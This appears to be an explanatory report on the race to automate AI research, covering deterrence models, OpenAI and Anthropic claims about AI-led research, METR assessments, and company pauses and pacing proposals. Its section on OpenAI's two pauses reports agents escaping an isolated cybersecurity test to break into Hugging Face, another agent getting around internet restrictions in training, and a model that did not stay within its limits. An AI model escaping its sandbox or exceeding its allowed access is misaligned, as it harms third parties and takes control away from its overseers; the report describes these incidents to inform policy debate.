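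*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on fear instead of trust to restrain rivals. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might start with spying and cyberattacks on the training of new models, and escalate to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the great powers. They also want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and to compete through better chips and wider use of AI.

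The threat works only if rivals can recognise such a bid in time to stop it. They can see a large data centre from space, but they can't see whether the AI inside has started to automate research. A government might also mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance, and an attack on a data centre could start the war the strategy is meant to prevent. Defenders of the strategy can reply that spies and hackers can learn a lot about AI companies, and that even a chance of sabotage makes such a bid less attractive. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities. These measures would make an attack less deadly, but they wouldn't settle what counts as a bid for dominance.

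Under a knowledge-sharing pact, the leader may have little reason to keep sharing once the laggard is too far behind to catch up. The threat of sabotage could solve this problem. If the laggard can damage the leader's data centres, the leader has a reason to keep sharing even when the gap is large. This works until the leader's AI becomes good enough to defend the data centres.

### Where the models agree

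All four formal models imply that restraint is harder when a short burst of speed can win a lot. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm gains a larger lead when it can work in secret, and in *Racing to Ruin*, it gains more by holding out when news travels slowly. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard refuses a pact when it is close enough to overtake the leader. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states usually take more risks when small leads are decisive. An AI that sped up its own development could make restraint harder in all these ways, because a few months of undetected work would produce a much larger advantage.

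Each model also relies heavily on an assumption that may not hold for AI.

| Model | Key assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Both firms know how large the hazard is and where the safety limit lies | Firms that underestimate the danger race when they would have paced |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Stopping is permanent and ends the danger | A greater danger can prolong the race, and firms can threaten to start again |
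| Stafford and Trager | The leader can keep the laggard a constant distance behind | The laggard overtakes the leader or loses its power to punish it |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Each state chooses its level of safety once | States can respond to what they learn, so openness may help them to enforce an agreement |

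## What have developers and states done so far?

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced how much AI was contributing to their own research. Each company chose its own measure and did its own scoring, so the announcements can't show which is ahead.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic claim

OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

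According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents work 3.1 working days for every eight hours its researchers work. In June, the agents still worked fewer hours than the researchers. The median researcher who uses coding agents uses more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 per 250-day working year.

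These figures measure how much work OpenAI gives its agents, but not how useful that work is. Three days of an agent's time on a pointless experiment add as much to the total as three days on a good one. Agents rarely did high-level planning, and people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. By Amdahl's law, if Claude had done that 26% instantly and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be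 larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

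Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, with those who had access to its best internal model estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right and progress had only doubled, the work that AI speeds up would have made up just over half of the research process. But they may well be overestimating. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

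Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August it said its models had not reached the threshold. METR partly disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finding it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models already had. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on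 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

### Who else is trying?

Elon Musk said in March that humans were gradually becoming less involved as xAI's models helped to build their successors. He thought the process might be fully automated by the end of 2026, and by 2027 at the latest. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. One start-up pursuing this goal is called Recursive Superintelligence. Microsoft has been more reserved. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, wants a "humanist superintelligence" with limits on its autonomy.

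These statements are hard to compare because the companies don't all mean the same thing by self-improvement. In October, TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a report on the companies' efforts as a rare look at work that the companies themselves call dangerous. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026), a paper for the research institute RAND, concluded in the same month that no AI system known to the public sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

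Chinese developers have similar plans. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that in March Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI model development, told officials and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. In September Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round, or up to $3 billion, on its next models and a "fully self-training system". It did not say how much would go to the self-training system.

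That month, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a road map for AI self-improvement. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes its five stages. At first, an AI system only carries out improvements that engineers have designed. It then chooses how to improve itself, and later works out what new information or experience it needs and keeps adapting after its release. In the last stage, it refines the methods used to improve AI. The researchers count a change as recursive self-improvement only if it lasts beyond a single task and successor systems inherit it.

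The road map is a research paper, not a government plan, and it gives no dates. It predicts that software engineering will move through the stages more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, and that automated AI research will give developers a competitive advantage by making development faster and cheaper.

### What governments are paying for

The main government programmes aim to speed up science. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform and to use AI on problems such as fusion energy, new materials and biotechnology. The department wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade, which requires growth of about 7% a year.

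China started a national programme on AI for science in 2023. In August 2025, the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which put science and technology first among six areas for AI adoption. It also aimed for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan fits Jeffrey Ding's view that a great power gains more from spreading a technology than from inventing it.

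Neither programme's declared aim is self-improving AI, but scientific research can also advance AI. The Genesis Mission, for instance, covers semiconductors, and better chips would help AI research. Governments could also use self-improving systems built by private companies. Still, the race to automate AI research is so far mostly between companies, which fund it with money from customers and investors.

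### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026, both times because its agents had escaped their limits. In July, hundreds of agents in a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had spent two weeks with some reinforcement learning paused, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August while it improved security and monitoring. On 3 September, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

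Later that month an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which those models used tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. By late November OpenAI had released newer versions, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. The second pause therefore led OpenAI to cancel one public release but did not keep it out of the market for long.

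OpenAI made these pauses without waiting for anyone else, but they don't show that it was willing to slow down for the sake of an agreement with rivals. A company whose agents attack other companies risks lawsuits, new laws and the loss of its customers, so OpenAI would have had reason to stop even if it cared only about profit.

### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments and the industry to manage the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

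Amodei committed Anthropic to the outside evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind also supported the call to slow down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, and Mark Zuckerberg said laboratories could police themselves.

Later in September, senior researchers from competing companies jointly warned that an intelligence explosion could squeeze years of progress into months. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. They asked companies to reveal how much of their AI research they had automated, and political leaders to negotiate international agreements. They signed the appeal as individuals,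 so it did not commit their employers.

Trump rejected pacing, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and told the United Nations that the United States would refuse any global scheme to control AI. But he took two smaller steps at the end of September. He agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. A few days later, he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

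Neither step limits how fast anyone may develop AI. But they could make a later limit easier to agree on, since countries that report incidents to each other and companies that admit auditors will find it harder to hide what they are doing. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange no later than November. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) praised the incident channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. There was still no shared limit on pace, which was the second part of his September plan.

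### Anthropic's six weeks

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security problems.

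Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could detect misuse better. Finally, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

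The length of the wait matters. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or about one every six weeks. On a rough calculation, if each model advanced the frontier, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capability research for a third of the time. A 60-day wait is longer than the gap between models, so researchers would always be using a model one or two versions old. With a 90-day wait, it would be two or three versions old. A 14-day wait therefore slightly slows the loop in which each model helps develop the next, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could weaken that loop considerably, unless older models are nearly as good at research.

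Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety research. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus for investors. Companies can face legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus, so the delay was probably real, though its exact length is uncertain.

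The critics are right that Anthropic kept competing. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A company manager told reporters that Anthropic had called for "pacing, not pausing". That is consistent with what Amodei wrote, since he considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, but it also means that most of the sacrifice his restraint requires is still to come.

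### Did the pauses cost anyone their position?

In October, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he called a later six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

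Public rankings would hardly show such a loss. At its recent pace, Epoch AI's general index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks and about half a point in two weeks, the length of OpenAI's pause. That half point is less than the margin of error in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. OpenAI and Anthropic both stayed near the top after their earlier pauses, but the effect of the delay to pretraining can't appear until Anthropic releases the resulting model in 2027.

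A delay also sets a company back less than its length suggests if it can use the time. While pretraining is on hold, Anthropic can run experiments on its existing models or sell more computing to customers. But its rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

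Investors seem not to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 10% on the day the essay came out, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

Developers and governments still cite their rivals as a reason for speed. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and Anthropic had earlier said it would slow down or pause only if competitors around the world verifiably did the same. By November it had delayed a training run by six weeks without that assurance. The delay fits models in which a leader slows down alone because the danger outweighs the growth it loses. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Anthropic lost little by waiting six weeks.

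Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that others copy its safety practices, but he acknowledges that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race for superintelligence as well as for better safety, when it could also influence safety practices from second place. Amodei agrees that the strategy works from behind, but thinks it works less well.

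### A race for the accelerator, or for customers?

Most of this conduct would make sense even if nobody expected automated research to give its owner a lasting advantage. Coding agents are a profitable product, and a company that sells them will use them itself. It will also keep its methods secret, raise as much money as it can and release new models before its rivals do. McCandlish gave both a commercial reason and a safety reason for the redactions, so even Anthropic's secrecy doesn't establish what the company is competing for.

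A developer's use of its best model is more informative. A company that wants customers should sell the model as soon as it safely can, while a company that wants the accelerator might prefer to keep it for its own research. Anthropic has several unreleased models that are better than anything it sells, and its general pause on releases lasts much longer than its 14-day limit on using a new model for research. A race for the accelerator would explain this, but so would safety, because a model can be more dangerous in the hands of millions of customers than inside the company. Safety is Anthropic's stated reason, and it will look more convincing if the company releases these models soon after it gets better at detecting misuse. If Anthropic finds new reasons to keep them, the race explanation will look more convincing.

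Another sign of a race for research-accelerating AI would be developers moving chips from paying customers to research, even when this lowers their revenue for years. The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to coding agents doesn't show such a shift, because the chips may have come from other research. It would also suggest such a race if a developer sped up in response to a rival's progress in automating research when the rival had released no new product.

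Sarma and colleagues found that no frontier developer systematically reports the figures needed for such tests, including how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, and how many improvements came from an AI's ideas. OpenAI has asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI. In November it also published how its models' ability to predict text had improved over time, and proposed this as a common measure for pacing. That measure could show whether developers were speeding up, but not whether AI was the cause or what they hoped to win.
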